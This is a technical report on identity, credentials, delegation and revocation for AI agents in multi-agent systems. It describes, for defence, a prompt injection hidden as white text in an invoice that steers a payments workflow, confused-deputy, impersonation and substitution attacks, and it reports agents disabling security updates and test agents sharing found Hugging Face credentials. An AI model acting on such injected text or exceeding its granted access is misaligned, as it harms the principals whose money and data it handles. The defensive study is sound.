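# Agent identity and topology in multi-agent AI systems: registering, verifying and revoking agents

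## Agents, credentials and the problem of unknown participants

Agent identity management is the part of computer security that covers how an AI agent on a network gets a name, how it proves that the name is its own, whose authority it acts on, and how that authority is revoked. The related subject of topology covers the connections among agents, including who delegated authority to whom and who can send messages to whom. Most of the tools come from older systems for managing staff logins and ordinary software accounts.

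Agents that deal with other agents are more recent. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to reach tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for agents to talk to one another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the aim with a traveller who asks one agent to arrange a trip. That agent makes the arrangements with the agents of the hotel and train companies. The hotel then has to decide whether to accept a booking from a program it has never dealt with.

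In this report, an agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts through tools until a task ends. The model proposes a step, such as a database query, an email or a payment. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.

### Agents as a graph

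*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls a system multi-agent when more than one agent operates in it and those agents can affect what the others do or know. Under the report's definition, a link between agents can be a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file that both agents read and write, so two agents that edit the same spreadsheet are linked even if they never message each other. Each running copy has its own working context and counts as a separate agent, so ten copies of one design are ten agents.

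A multi-agent system is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of nodes joined by lines. The agents are the nodes, and the lines are arrows when direction matters, such as when one agent passes authority to another.

Suppose a company's finance director wants supplier invoices paid and, separately, wants the payments checked. The director authorises a Payments agent for the first job and an Audit agent for the second. Both need to know what the invoices contain, so both delegate that work to a shared agent, Reader. Some invoices arrive in foreign languages, and Reader passes those to Translator, an agent that a second company runs. The delegation graph has five arrows:

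- finance director to Payments
- finance director to Audit
- Payments to Reader
- Audit to Reader
- Reader to Translator

Two features of this graph cause much of the trouble. First, Reader has two incoming arrows, so knowing that a request comes from Reader does not settle whether Reader is working for Payments or for Audit, which may have passed on different permissions. Second, the last arrow leads outside the company. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation fully controls a link between its own agents, while a link to another organisation's agent depends on a contract or a platform's terms, and a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance at all.

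Messages can travel in the opposite direction to authority. Payments delegates to Reader, but Reader sends the text of the invoice back to Payments. A second map, the communication graph, therefore records who can send messages to whom. SAGA, one of the designs that the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers, similarly separates permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow.

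Setups like the one in the example are not yet very common. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few connected their agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent starts several workers and divides a job among them. Elsewhere, agents were more likely to interact by accident, through a shared document or calendar.

### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

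Nearly every method of proving an agent's identity relies on a key pair, two linked numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. No known method can recover the private key from the public key in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer.

To make a digital signature, Reader feeds a message and its private key into a signing algorithm, which produces a short string. Anyone with Reader's public key can check the string against the message. If a single character of the message has changed, the check fails. A successful check therefore shows that the signer held the private key and that nobody has altered the message since, but not that the message is true.

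*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity scheme for autonomous agents, assumes signatures that are "existentially unforgeable under adaptive chosen message attack". This means that an attacker who can have Reader sign any messages they like, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures, still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message Reader never signed. The assumption covers only forgery, so it doesn't protect against someone who copies the private key off a disk, or who records a genuine signed order and sends it again. Protocols deal with resent orders by including a time or a one-off number in whatever the agent signs.

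A certificate attaches a name to a public key, which is otherwise an anonymous number. An issuer whom others already trust signs a statement that the key belongs to Reader until a given date. If Payments trusts the issuer, it can check a key it has never seen before. Certificates need not be secret, because a copy is not enough to pass as the agent. To authenticate an agent, the other side sends a fresh random number and asks the agent to sign it, which a thief with only the certificate cannot do. Translator's issuer may be the second company, in which case the first company has to decide whether to trust that issuer.

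A token is data that a server issues to show that its holder may do something, such as read the invoice folder until five o'clock. OAuth, a widely used standard, uses tokens to give an application limited access to someone's account without the password. Many are bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by security engineers at the US standards agency, warns that neither bearer tokens nor fixed API keys (long passwords for programs) prove identity, and that people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent can show its certificate to a stranger without risk, but a stranger who is shown its bearer token can use it.

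### Four questions about one payment

A bank's software receives an order to pay a supplier €48,000, and the order names the Payments agent as its sender. The software is the relying party, which means it must accept or refuse the order.

The recipient first needs to know which agent sent the message. This step, identification, fails if the name could refer to either of two running copies of Payments, or to the director in person. The next step is authentication, in which the sender proves that the name is its own, here with the signed random number. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, adds that an agent acting for a user requires two such proofs: one for the agent's software, and one for the user and the user's intention to delegate.

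Then comes authorization: may this agent do this, for this principal, now? *Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives a formal definition with four inputs, a user u, an agent A, a permission p and a time t:

Authorized(u, A, p, t) is true exactly when (u, A) ∈ Own, Revoked(u, A, p, t) is false, and Del contains a delegation (u, A, p, t_start, t_end) with t_start ≤ t ≤ t_end.

Own lists which user owns which agent, Del lists delegations with their start and end times, and Revoked lists withdrawn delegations. If the director owns Payments, has delegated to it payments of up to €50,000 for all of March, and has not withdrawn that delegation, an order for €48,000 on 12 March passes. The definition covers an owner and its own agent, but not the director and Translator, because the director's company does not own Translator. Authority passed through several delegations needs additional rules. *Overlaying Governance*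 (2026) proposes that agent systems check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited by delegation at the time of the request.

Now suppose the invoice is a duplicate of one the company paid last week. The name is right, the signature is valid and the amount is within the limit, so the company pays twice. The formula has no input that bears on a fourth question, whether the act was wise or was what the principal wanted. This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates to avoid restarts, which it has permission to do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces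 part of the difficulty to the models, which can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

### What can go wrong

The threats to a system of agents fall at different points along these four questions.

- Impersonation: an agent presents a proof that checks out for an identifier belonging to somebody else. A cruder version, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls squatting, is to publish a malicious agent under a legitimate-looking name and wait for others to call it.
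- Sybil attack: one party poses as many separate agents. If Reader sent a contract to three translation agents and took the majority version, a single operator behind two of them could decide the wording.
- Stolen token: a thief presents a token or key that a server issued to a real agent. In a 2026 incident that Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* recounts, OpenAI agents under test found working credentials for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and passed access details to one another.
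- Unregistered agent: a program takes part although nobody has recorded who answers for it. South describes servers with open registration, where any client can obtain credentials without a link to a developer or organisation.
- Agent that outlives its dismissal: an operator shuts down a supervising agent, and the agents it started carry on unseen. In the example, the director could stop both Payments and Audit and leave Reader still sending documents to Translator.
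- Hijacked agent: a registered, properly identified agent follows an attacker's instructions.

Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input that makes its model follow the attacker. This works because a language model processes its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document as one run of text, and cannot reliably separate instructions it should follow from text it should only read. An attacker might send the company an invoice with a line in white type on a white background, stating that the supplier has a new bank account and that all outstanding sums are due there today. The director doesn't see the line, but Reader does and copies it into its summary. Payments then receives the summary from a trusted agent whose certificate and signature are both valid, so the attacker doesn't need a key.

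Reader has no authority to make payments, which limits what it can do directly if it is hijacked. But it can send a request to Payments, which has that authority. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party without a permission gets another party that has the permission to act on its behalf. Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to treat requests from other agents as already approved, and that malicious instructions can copy themselves from one agent to the next. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and through it gains the agent's excessive access, which is enough to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

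### Why older identity systems struggle

An ordinary company's identity system is designed for people, whose number is known and changes slowly. They join, get an account, change jobs and leave on recorded dates. According to PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, an interview with a co-founder of the security vendor Sequretek, a person can create an agent in under a minute, and a developer can do so inside a business application without involving the central identity system. The agent may exist for seconds or for years. This helps explain why many companies do not know how many agents they have.

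Copying is a harder problem than speed. Unlike a fingerprint, which belongs to one person, an agent can be duplicated. An operator can run the same model with the same instructions and key on a thousand machines, and the relying party will see a single agent. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce an agent's uniqueness without tying it to particular hardware.

Many agents have no identity of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as independent identities. Another 45.6 per cent ran them on shared API keys, and others let them use people's credentials. NIST describes the same practice on developers' computers, where an agent running under its user's account has all of that user's access. If the Payments agent used the director's login, the bank's log would show that the director made the payment, and an investigator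 would have no way to tell which of them had made it.

Finally, agents create other agents, and each new one needs a name, a credential and a limit on its authority when it is created. Usually no person is present to supply them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators cannot always see the resulting chains of agents.

Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. NIST's engineers regard shared passwords, long-lived tokens and overly broad access as faults that identity managers have fought for decades, and they want agents built on existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues argue that systems made for people cannot be adequately extended to agents, and that designers must start again from first principles. The experience of the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, offers some support for the second view. Biometric Update reports that Kantara's risk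 group set out to extend its existing framework to agents and ended up writing a separate one.

South's white paper suggests that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses tools inside one trust domain (a set of participants whose credentials come from the same issuing authority) and a user is present while it works. They may fall short once agents cross into another domain, run for hours unattended or pass tasks on to other agents. By that measure, the director's two arrows, to Payments and to Audit, mostly require applying known methods properly. The two arrows into Reader are harder, although one company still controls both ends. Reader to Translator is the hardest of the five, because the director's company cannot inspect the computers Translator runs on and has to rely on what the second company is willing to prove.

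## What an agent identifier refers to

An identifier works only if the parties that rely on it agree on what it names. The name "Reader" could refer to a private key, a running process, some code, a version of a language model, a set of instructions, a store of memories, or whatever the finance director's company runs under that name. An operator can change one of these without changing the others. A draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, gives each agent exactly one identifier, so somebody has to decide what counts as one agent in order to apply it.

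### Four events in the life of Reader

Suppose Reader's key, code, instructions and memory sit in a folder on a company server, and its code calls a language model that an outside provider hosts. Reader restarts after a power cut. Weeks later, its operator switches it to a newer model. At the end of the month, the operator copies the folder to a second server so that both copies can share the work. After a bad update, the operator restores the folder from the previous day's backup. The table shows whether the agent is still Reader after each event, depending on what has to stay the same.

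| What must stay the same | Restart | Model upgrade | Copy into two | Return to yesterday's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | Yes | Yes | Both copies are Reader | Yes |
| Running process | No | Only if the process keeps running | Only the original is Reader | No |
| Code | Yes | Yes | Both copies are Reader | Yes, unless the code changed today |
| Model version | Yes | No | Both copies are Reader | Yes, unless the model changed today |
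| Instructions | Yes | Yes | Both copies are Reader | Yes, unless they changed today |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | Both, until their memories diverge | No, today's memories are gone |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Both copies are Reader | Yes |

A company would normally want its agent Reader to keep the same identifier after a restart, and would want to distinguish two copies of Reader in its logs. Only an identifier tied to the running process distinguishes the copies from the start, but it changes when Reader restarts. An identifier tied to Reader's key survives the restart, but both copies share it. An identifier tied to the owner is too broad to be of much use, since the company also owns the agents Payments and Audit.

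Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, conclude that a label stored inside an agent cannot establish its identity, because anyone who copies the agent copies the label. They add two requirements: a record of which earlier version each version came from, and the authority to continue as that agent, which only one successor may hold at a time. In their protocol, moving an agent to a new server raises a counter. If Reader moves to a new server when its counter is at 7, its new requests carry an 8. If the old server comes back online, any service that checks the counter will refuse its requests because they still carry a 7.

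This protects only the services that perform the check. Zhao and Zhao note that outside services such as Slack do not perform it, so a stray copy with working credentials could still act there until somebody revoked those credentials.

### Whether a new model makes a new agent

Models change often, so the upgrade column matters most in practice. Zhao and Zhao define the persistent agent as a declared identity, its memory and its versioned software, and they treat the model, the server and the chat window as replaceable equipment. To test this, they moved one working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, and then switched its chat service from Slack to Telegram. The identity record, the memory, the software version and the identifiers of 22 past tasks all survived. This evidence comes from the authors' own private records of a single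 agent and covers only stored data. The agent may well have behaved differently on the new model.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) studies whether an agent still behaves according to a declared description of itself when its underlying model changes. The paper separates this from cryptographic identity and from proof that two runs belong to the same agent for security purposes. The separation is sensible because two copies with the same memory will give the same answers about who they are.

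Reader might lose its permissions after an upgrade even if it keeps its name. The director approved Reader after seeing how it behaved on the old model, and the new model might be easier to fool with hidden text in an invoice. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that, from the start, every grant of authority fix a list of the kinds of change the grant survives, called a transition envelope, and a limit on what the agent may ever do under the grant.

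If Reader's envelope includes a newer model from the same provider, Reader keeps its grant after the upgrade. If the operator switches to a provider that the envelope does not cover, a monitor outside the agent suspends the grant before Reader's next protected action, even when that action is well below the ceiling. Good performance can restore authority up to the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling, partly because the agent often produces the evidence of its own performance. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if every protected action passes through the monitor and the monitor correctly identifies what each action will do. They did not test the scheme on running agents.

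Whether an agent is still the same agent after an upgrade can therefore depend on why someone is asking. An auditor tracing last month's errors wants one name for the agent before and after the upgrade, but a bank deciding whether to honour a permission granted before the upgrade needs to know that the upgrade happened.

### Instances and classes

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to instances of AI systems. They define an instance as a system together with a particular user and a history of interaction, roughly one chat session. They chose this unit because two sessions with the same system can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

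The proposed AI identifier is modelled on the aircraft tail number, which identifies one aeroplane and lets people look up both its maintenance history and facts about every aeroplane of the same type. The AI identifier would have two parts, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system would share the first part, and the second would be unique to each instance. For example, an invoice-reading agent might have the ID `invoice-reader-3:0417`. The full ID would also contain or link to other information, such as the developer's published description of the system, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one came from or created.

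Identifying both the instance and its class helps after something goes wrong. If Reader misreads invoices because someone planted a false note in its memory, the incident belongs on the record of instance 0417. If the cause is a weakness in the model, it belongs on the record of the whole class, where other companies that run `invoice-reader-3` can find it.

The proposal also covers most of the events in the table. A reloaded instance keeps its old ID because its earlier incidents are still relevant to how it may behave. When a user branches a conversation into two, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the common ancestor. Replacing the model or training it further changes the system part of the ID. A relying party that stored Reader's full identifier would therefore not recognise Reader after an upgrade unless it followed a link from the new identifier to the old one.

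An ID is also useful only if it is reliably tied to the agent that presents it. An attacker can take a genuine, correctly signed ID and attach it to a different agent, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. They suggest cryptographically binding the ID to each output, as existing standards bind information about a photograph's origin to the photograph.

The paper acknowledges gaps in its proposal. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session, and the company running the system may not notice that the new instance descends from the old one. People who run models on their own computers have no company to issue IDs. The paper recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and advises services to keep admitting instances without IDs.

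A year later, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, placed IDs within a larger set of systems that would operate outside the agents themselves. Two additions bear on what an identifier refers to:

- Identity binding connects an agent to a person or company that can answer for what it does. The connection need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a legal claim, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.
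- Certification attaches checkable claims to an instance, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has given it. The issuer needs a way to withdraw a claim, because a description of an agent's behaviour can become outdated as the agent runs.

The agent ID then holds these together. The 2025 paper also broadens the definition of an instance to include its tools and memory, and suggests using IDs to connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. An OAuth token cannot do this because it applies to one service and does not reveal that the same agent is active at another. However, the paper warns that a recognisable ID can help attackers pick out valuable agents, and that IDs are of little use until other parties recognise them. Neither paper includes an implementation of the system it describes, so the case for instance IDs rests on scenarios and comparisons with other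 industries.

### Where an identifier is valid and how long it lasts

Chan and colleagues compare an agent instance to a process in an operating system, which has a number that the system uses to monitor or stop it. But that number is meaningful on only one computer, and the computer can later give it to a different process.

A local identifier of this kind is unique only within a stated domain. "Reader" is enough inside the director's company, but the company that runs Translator may have its own Reader. Requests between the two companies need a global identifier, which no two agents anywhere share. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes decentralised identifiers for this purpose. An organisation can create one without applying to a central office, and others can use it to look up the agent's public key. A unique identifier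 does not show that an agent is trustworthy, so Translator still needs some other basis for accepting Reader's documents.

Huang and colleagues also sort agents by lifespan and origin. A persistent agent, such as Reader, keeps one identifier across sessions and restarts for as long as its core attributes and memory last.

A short-lived agent gets a new identifier each time it runs, even if it runs for only seconds. If Translator's company starts a new worker for each of 3,000 invoices, it needs 3,000 identifiers. Having so many is inconvenient, but if the workers shared one identifier, nobody could tell from the log which of them changed an invoice amount from €4,800 to €48,000.

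When an agent creates another, the new agent gets its own identifier and a verifiable link to its parent. For example, an agent named Reader might split a 300-page contract among ten helpers, each with a link back to Reader. Helpers are often short-lived, so an investigator may need the link after both the helper and its parent have stopped. The link records where a helper came from, but what the helper may do depends on delegation.

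### Identity by position

Many multi-agent systems use none of these identifiers and instead identify an agent by its position in the workflow. For example, a developer writes a workflow in which step three sends an invoice to the reading agent, Reader, and waits for a reply. The software assumes that whatever replies at that step is Reader, without checking.

The weakness is easiest to see when something fails. Suppose Reader does not reply in time and the workflow tries again. A different process may now be answering at the same address, perhaps a harmless replacement or perhaps a program that an attacker has put there. Nothing in the workflow tells them apart. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, propose a different rule. For a process p and an agent a:

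id(p) = a if and only if verify_cred(p, a) = 1

Here verify_cred is a cryptographic check of a lasting credential that belongs to a, and it returns 1 when p passes. Because the condition is "if and only if", a process that passes Reader's check counts as Reader wherever it runs, and a process that fails does not, even if it replies at Reader's address in the correct format.

Bappy and colleagues examined 147 recorded runs of agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-Bench Lite, and found missing checks that would permit a substitution in 77 of them (52 per cent). In 45 runs, agents repeated a failed call with no check that the second attempt reached the same endpoint as the first. No attacker was involved, so the figures measure how often checks were missing, not how often anyone exploits their absence. Missing checks were most common in the SWE-Bench Lite runs (84 per cent), in which a single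 agent called tools. Much of the evidence therefore concerns unverified tools rather than one agent standing in for another.

The authors then tested substitution attacks in a pipeline of ten agents, including a planner, two researchers, a coder and several reviewers. Impostors took the place of up to two of the three agents working in parallel, and an attack counted as successful if later agents accepted the impostor's content and passed it on. The success rate was between 76 and 78 per cent on all three models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5). This narrow range suggests that the missing check matters more here than the choice of model.

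Substitution did less damage to the final answers than you would expect from its success rate, because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false content. It is unclear how substitution compares with the other three attacks in the study, because the paper calls prompt injection the most effective of the four but reports the lowest success rates for it, 61 to 72 per cent.

Bappy and colleagues did not repeat the attacks with the credential check in place, so their experiment shows the exposure but not how much of it the formula would remove. The check should stop an impostor without a credential, but it would not stop the real Reader from passing on instructions hidden in an invoice. If an operator copies Reader's folder, including its key, the original and the copy both satisfy the formula.

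### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Copying becomes more serious when the identifier carries authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that can rewrite their own code, split into several versions and return to earlier ones. If an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units splits in two, each copy passes inspection because neither has more authority than the original had, but together they can spend 200.

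Their remedy separates an agent's content from its authority. Each new version is a generation with its own sequence number and a recorded parent, even if its files match an earlier version byte for byte. A ledger outside the agents' control records how much authority each generation holds. When an agent forks, two things happen in a single step: the parent loses the power to act, and the children receive shares that add up to no more than what the parent had left. For a budget, the rule across the whole family is:

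amount already spent + amounts that active generations still hold ≤ original grant

Suppose Reader may send Translator 100 documents this month, and its grant allows two generations to hold that permission at once. Reader has sent 25 documents when the operator forks it into copies A and B. If each copy inherited the full grant of 100, the family could send 225 in total. If each inherited only the remaining 75, the total would still be 175. Under the conservation rule, the operator divides the 75, giving 40 to A and 35 to B.

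B then sends 20 documents and begins to make mistakes. The operator replaces it with yesterday's backup of Reader, made when Reader had sent only 10 documents and had 90 left. The ledger ignores that old balance and treats the restored version as a new generation that succeeds B, so it can receive at most the 15 documents that B had not yet sent.

| Event | Sent so far | Reader's balance | A's balance | B's balance | Restored version's balance | Total |
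|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fork | 25 | 75 | – | – | – | 100 |
| After the fork | 25 | 0 | 40 | 35 | – | 100 |
| B sends 20 documents | 45 | 0 | 40 | 15 | – | 100 |
| Yesterday's state replaces B | 45 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 15 | 100 |

Without the rule, the backup would have come back with its 90 documents, for a total of 175. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a reloaded instance should keep its old ID so that its past incidents remain visible. Zhu and Wang insist on a new ID to prevent an old permission from becoming valid again. A new identifier with a link to the old one would serve both aims.

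Agents can also combine their permissions in unauthorised ways, even when no budget is involved. Suppose A may read the payroll folder but not send anything outside the company, and B may send documents to Translator but not open payroll. If A passes a payroll file to B, the pair can send payroll data to Translator, which nobody authorised. Zhu and Wang therefore define a permission as a complete combination of action, data and destination, and require one generation to hold the whole combination. This works only if the software that checks B's request can detect that the file came from payroll.

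They tested a prototype on 32 cases they had designed, and it correctly allowed 14 and refused 18. A simpler rule that treats a grant as valid for as long as a session lasts allowed all 18 cases that should have been refused. Checking each copy separately against its parent's limit gave the right answer in 29 of the 32 cases, but missed the duplicated budget. They also killed the program at 16 points during a handover from one generation to the next, and it always recovered with exactly one generation active.

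The prototype is stricter than the general rule because it never lets two active generations hold the same permission. It would refuse the fork in the example and make the operator choose which copy may send documents to Translator. It controls only actions that pass through its ledger. It does not verify signatures or test whether a caller holds a private key, so it relies on another system to identify which copy is making the request.

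## How an agent receives and proves an identity

The ledger that Zhu and Wang proposed needs another system to establish which copy of an agent is calling. Companies already run such systems for ordinary programs, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use them for agents. The draft treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs access to other software, and combines existing standards without defining a new protocol. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. By September 2026, the IETF working group WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) had adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

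The draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) as a stack of layers. From the bottom up, the layers are the identifier, the credentials that tie it to a key, provisioning (issuing and renewing the credentials), authentication, authorization, and monitoring and remediation (recording what the agent did and reducing its access when something goes wrong).

Policy and compliance apply to all of these layers. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so if provisioning gives Reader's credential to the wrong program, that program will pass authentication as Reader.

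### From start-up to a first credential

Suppose the director's company names its agent `spiffe://buyer.example/finance/reader`. The name follows the format `spiffe://trust-domain/path` from SPIFFE, a widely deployed standard for naming software and issuing credentials to it. The company controls the trust domain `buyer.example` and chooses the path. AIMS requires each agent to have exactly one such identifier, which must stay the same for the life of the identity because permissions and audit records refer to it.

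*WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) notes that several running copies may share one identifier, so an operator has to give two copies of Reader different paths to tell them apart.

Reader starts without a password or a key. It gets its first credential in four steps:

1. Reader asks a provisioning service for a credential. In SPIRE, the main open-source implementation of SPIFFE, this request goes to a helper program on the same server.
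2. The service gathers evidence about the caller. SPIRE's helper asks the operating system which process is calling, which account it runs under and which program file it came from.
3. The service compares the evidence with the company's policy. A policy might reserve Reader's name for a process that runs under the account `reader` on the server `finance-2`, from a program file with a particular digital fingerprint.
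4. If the evidence matches, the software generates a key pair, and the issuer signs a credential that ties Reader's name to the public key.

This procedure lets Reader request its first credential without a password or other secret, which somebody would otherwise have to store on the server and protect.

Kasselman and colleagues call the check on the evidence "posture assessment". The evidence can also include measurements from security hardware, records of where the software came from, or an operator's own assertion. The result can affect whether the agent gets a credential, which name it gets, and how long the credential lasts. AIMS leaves the choice of evidence to each company, so two credentials in the same format can rest on very different checks. One signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier one may need several independent signals.

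Reader's language model runs on an outside provider's computers. The provisioning service can verify Reader's code and the setting that names the model, but no check on the server can verify which model the provider actually runs.

### What the credential contains

Campbell and colleagues define two forms of credential. A Workload Identity Certificate is a standard certificate with the agent's name in it, mainly for use when two programs set up a connection. A Workload Identity Token is a short signed text record that an agent can attach to individual messages. Reader's token would contain:

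- `sub`, the name `spiffe://buyer.example/finance/reader`
- `exp`, the time at which the token expires
- `cnf`, Reader's public key and the signing method that goes with it
- `jti`, an optional serial number for the token

The issuer signs the token's contents with its own key. To check the token, Payments reads the trust domain from the name and looks up the issuer keys that an administrator has configured for that domain. It must not use keys from any other domain. Without this restriction, the company that runs Translator could issue a valid-looking token for `spiffe://buyer.example/finance/reader`.

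Reader must sign something with the matching private key whenever it presents the token, so the token is not a bearer token. However, SPIFFE's older JWT-SVID format is a bearer credential, so a company that uses SPIFFE does not automatically get this protection. Campbell and colleagues list the older certificate as widely used or in production at three of four known implementations, while the token is at the beta, alpha or research stage.

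Credentials typically last for hours. Before Reader's credential expires, the provisioning service repeats its checks and issues a new one, usually with a new key pair. If the operator has changed Reader's code in the meantime, the fingerprint no longer matches and the renewal fails until somebody updates the policy. The short lifetime also limits how long a stolen key is useful.

### Static keys and the language model

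Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Like NIST, they object that these keys do not prove identity, and they add that the keys are usually long-lived and hard to replace.

Static keys are still the usual method. *Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 88 per cent required credentials, 53 per cent relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. A separate GitGuardian survey found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the protocol on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 still worked.

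AIMS also prohibits giving the language model access to any credential. The model may propose sending a summary of invoice 311 to Payments, but the code around the model attaches the token and signs the message. If Reader's key were in the model's input, an attacker could steal it with an invoice containing a hidden instruction to print the key.

Yaron Sheffer, an editor of related drafts, asked for this rule in a June 2026 review of AIMS, and it appears in the July version. In *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, a mailing-list reply that quotes the review, Bu (2026) suggests putting the keys behind a separate component that can refuse a request from the model. This matters because hiding the key only prevents its theft. A hijacked Reader can still propose a harmful request, and code that signs whatever the model proposes will sign it.

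### Authenticating the connection

Reader now has a name, a credential and a key, and it needs to send Payments the text of invoice 311. One way to prove its identity is mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with https. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do, and each signs data from the current exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. Payments can then treat Reader as the sender of everything that arrives over the connection.

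Payments has to check that the company's issuer signed the certificate and that the name in it is Reader's. Campbell and colleagues warn that the issuer's signature establishes only that the other side belongs to the trust domain. Audit has a certificate from the same issuer, so it could pass as Reader if Payments didn't check the name.

Many companies put a proxy between their programs, such as a load balancer that spreads requests over several servers. Reader's secure connection then ends at the proxy, which decrypts the request and sends it to Payments over a new connection. This breaks two things:

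- Payments authenticates the proxy, not Reader. It has to rely on the proxy to report who sent each request.
- The proxy can read and change the request. An attacker who controls it could turn €4,800 into €48,000, and both connections would still pass their checks.

### Authenticating each message

To get past the proxy, Reader can sign each message. The WIMSE group is working on two ways to do this, both of which send the identity token with the message.

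A proof token is a second, smaller token that Reader signs for one message. It names the intended recipient and contains an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. The hash is a short value computed from the identity token, and it changes if the token changes. The proof token shows Payments that the sender holds Reader's key, but it does not cover the invoice text.

An HTTP message signature covers the request itself. Under Salowey and Sheffer (2026), *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, Reader signs the type of request, the path and query in the address, the identity token and a hash of the message body. Payments then hashes the body it receives. If the proxy has changed the amount, its hash won't match the signed one, and Payments rejects the request.

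Reader's signature includes a field, `wimse-aud`, that names the intended recipient. Reader does not sign the host name in the address, because proxies often rewrite it for legitimate reasons and the signature would then fail. Payments compares `wimse-aud` with its own configuration and must not compare it with the host name in the request, which a proxy could have changed.

| | Mutual TLS | Proof token | HTTP message signature |
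|---|---|---|---|
| What Reader signs | Data from the set-up of the connection | A small token for one message | The main parts of the request |
| Reader's proof gets past a proxy that decrypts traffic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payments can detect that the proxy changed the invoice text | No | No | Yes |
| Works with systems other than HTTP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payments can sign its reply | No, the connection protects it | No | Yes |

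If Reader prefers signed replies but also accepts unsigned ones, a proxy can remove the signature and Reader will still accept the reply. Salowey and Sheffer therefore let Reader state in its request that the reply must be signed, in which case Reader must reject an unsigned one. The reply also repeats a random number from the request, so a proxy cannot pass off a genuine answer to one request as the answer to another.

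Message signatures work best for short exchanges. An agent that streams its answer word by word cannot easily sign the whole answer in advance. In a review of AIMS, Sheffer asked how the scheme should apply to long streaming sessions.

### Limiting replay

A proxy that cannot alter a signed message can still record it and send it again, which is called a replay. The signature on a message should therefore expire within minutes, even though the identity token may be valid for hours. In an example from Salowey and Sheffer, the signature lasts five minutes.

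Within those minutes, Payments can recognise a repeated message by its nonce, a random number that Reader includes in the signed data. The nonce must contain at least 64 random bits. With a million messages in the same period, the chance that any two share a nonce by accident is about one in 37 million (roughly n²/2⁶⁵ for n messages), so Payments can treat a repeated nonce as a replay.

This works only if Payments records the nonces it receives. Suppose Payments runs on three servers that don't share their lists of nonces. Reader's message reaches the first server at 10:00. At 10:02, the proxy sends a copy to the second server, which has no record of the nonce and accepts it. Salowey and Sheffer recommend checking for repeats but don't require servers to share their lists, because synchronising them can be difficult, and they don't claim replay protection as a goal of the protocol. For a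 request that moves money, Payments should also check whether it has already paid the invoice, which would catch the copy on any server with access to the payment records.

### A platform that vouches for thousands of agents

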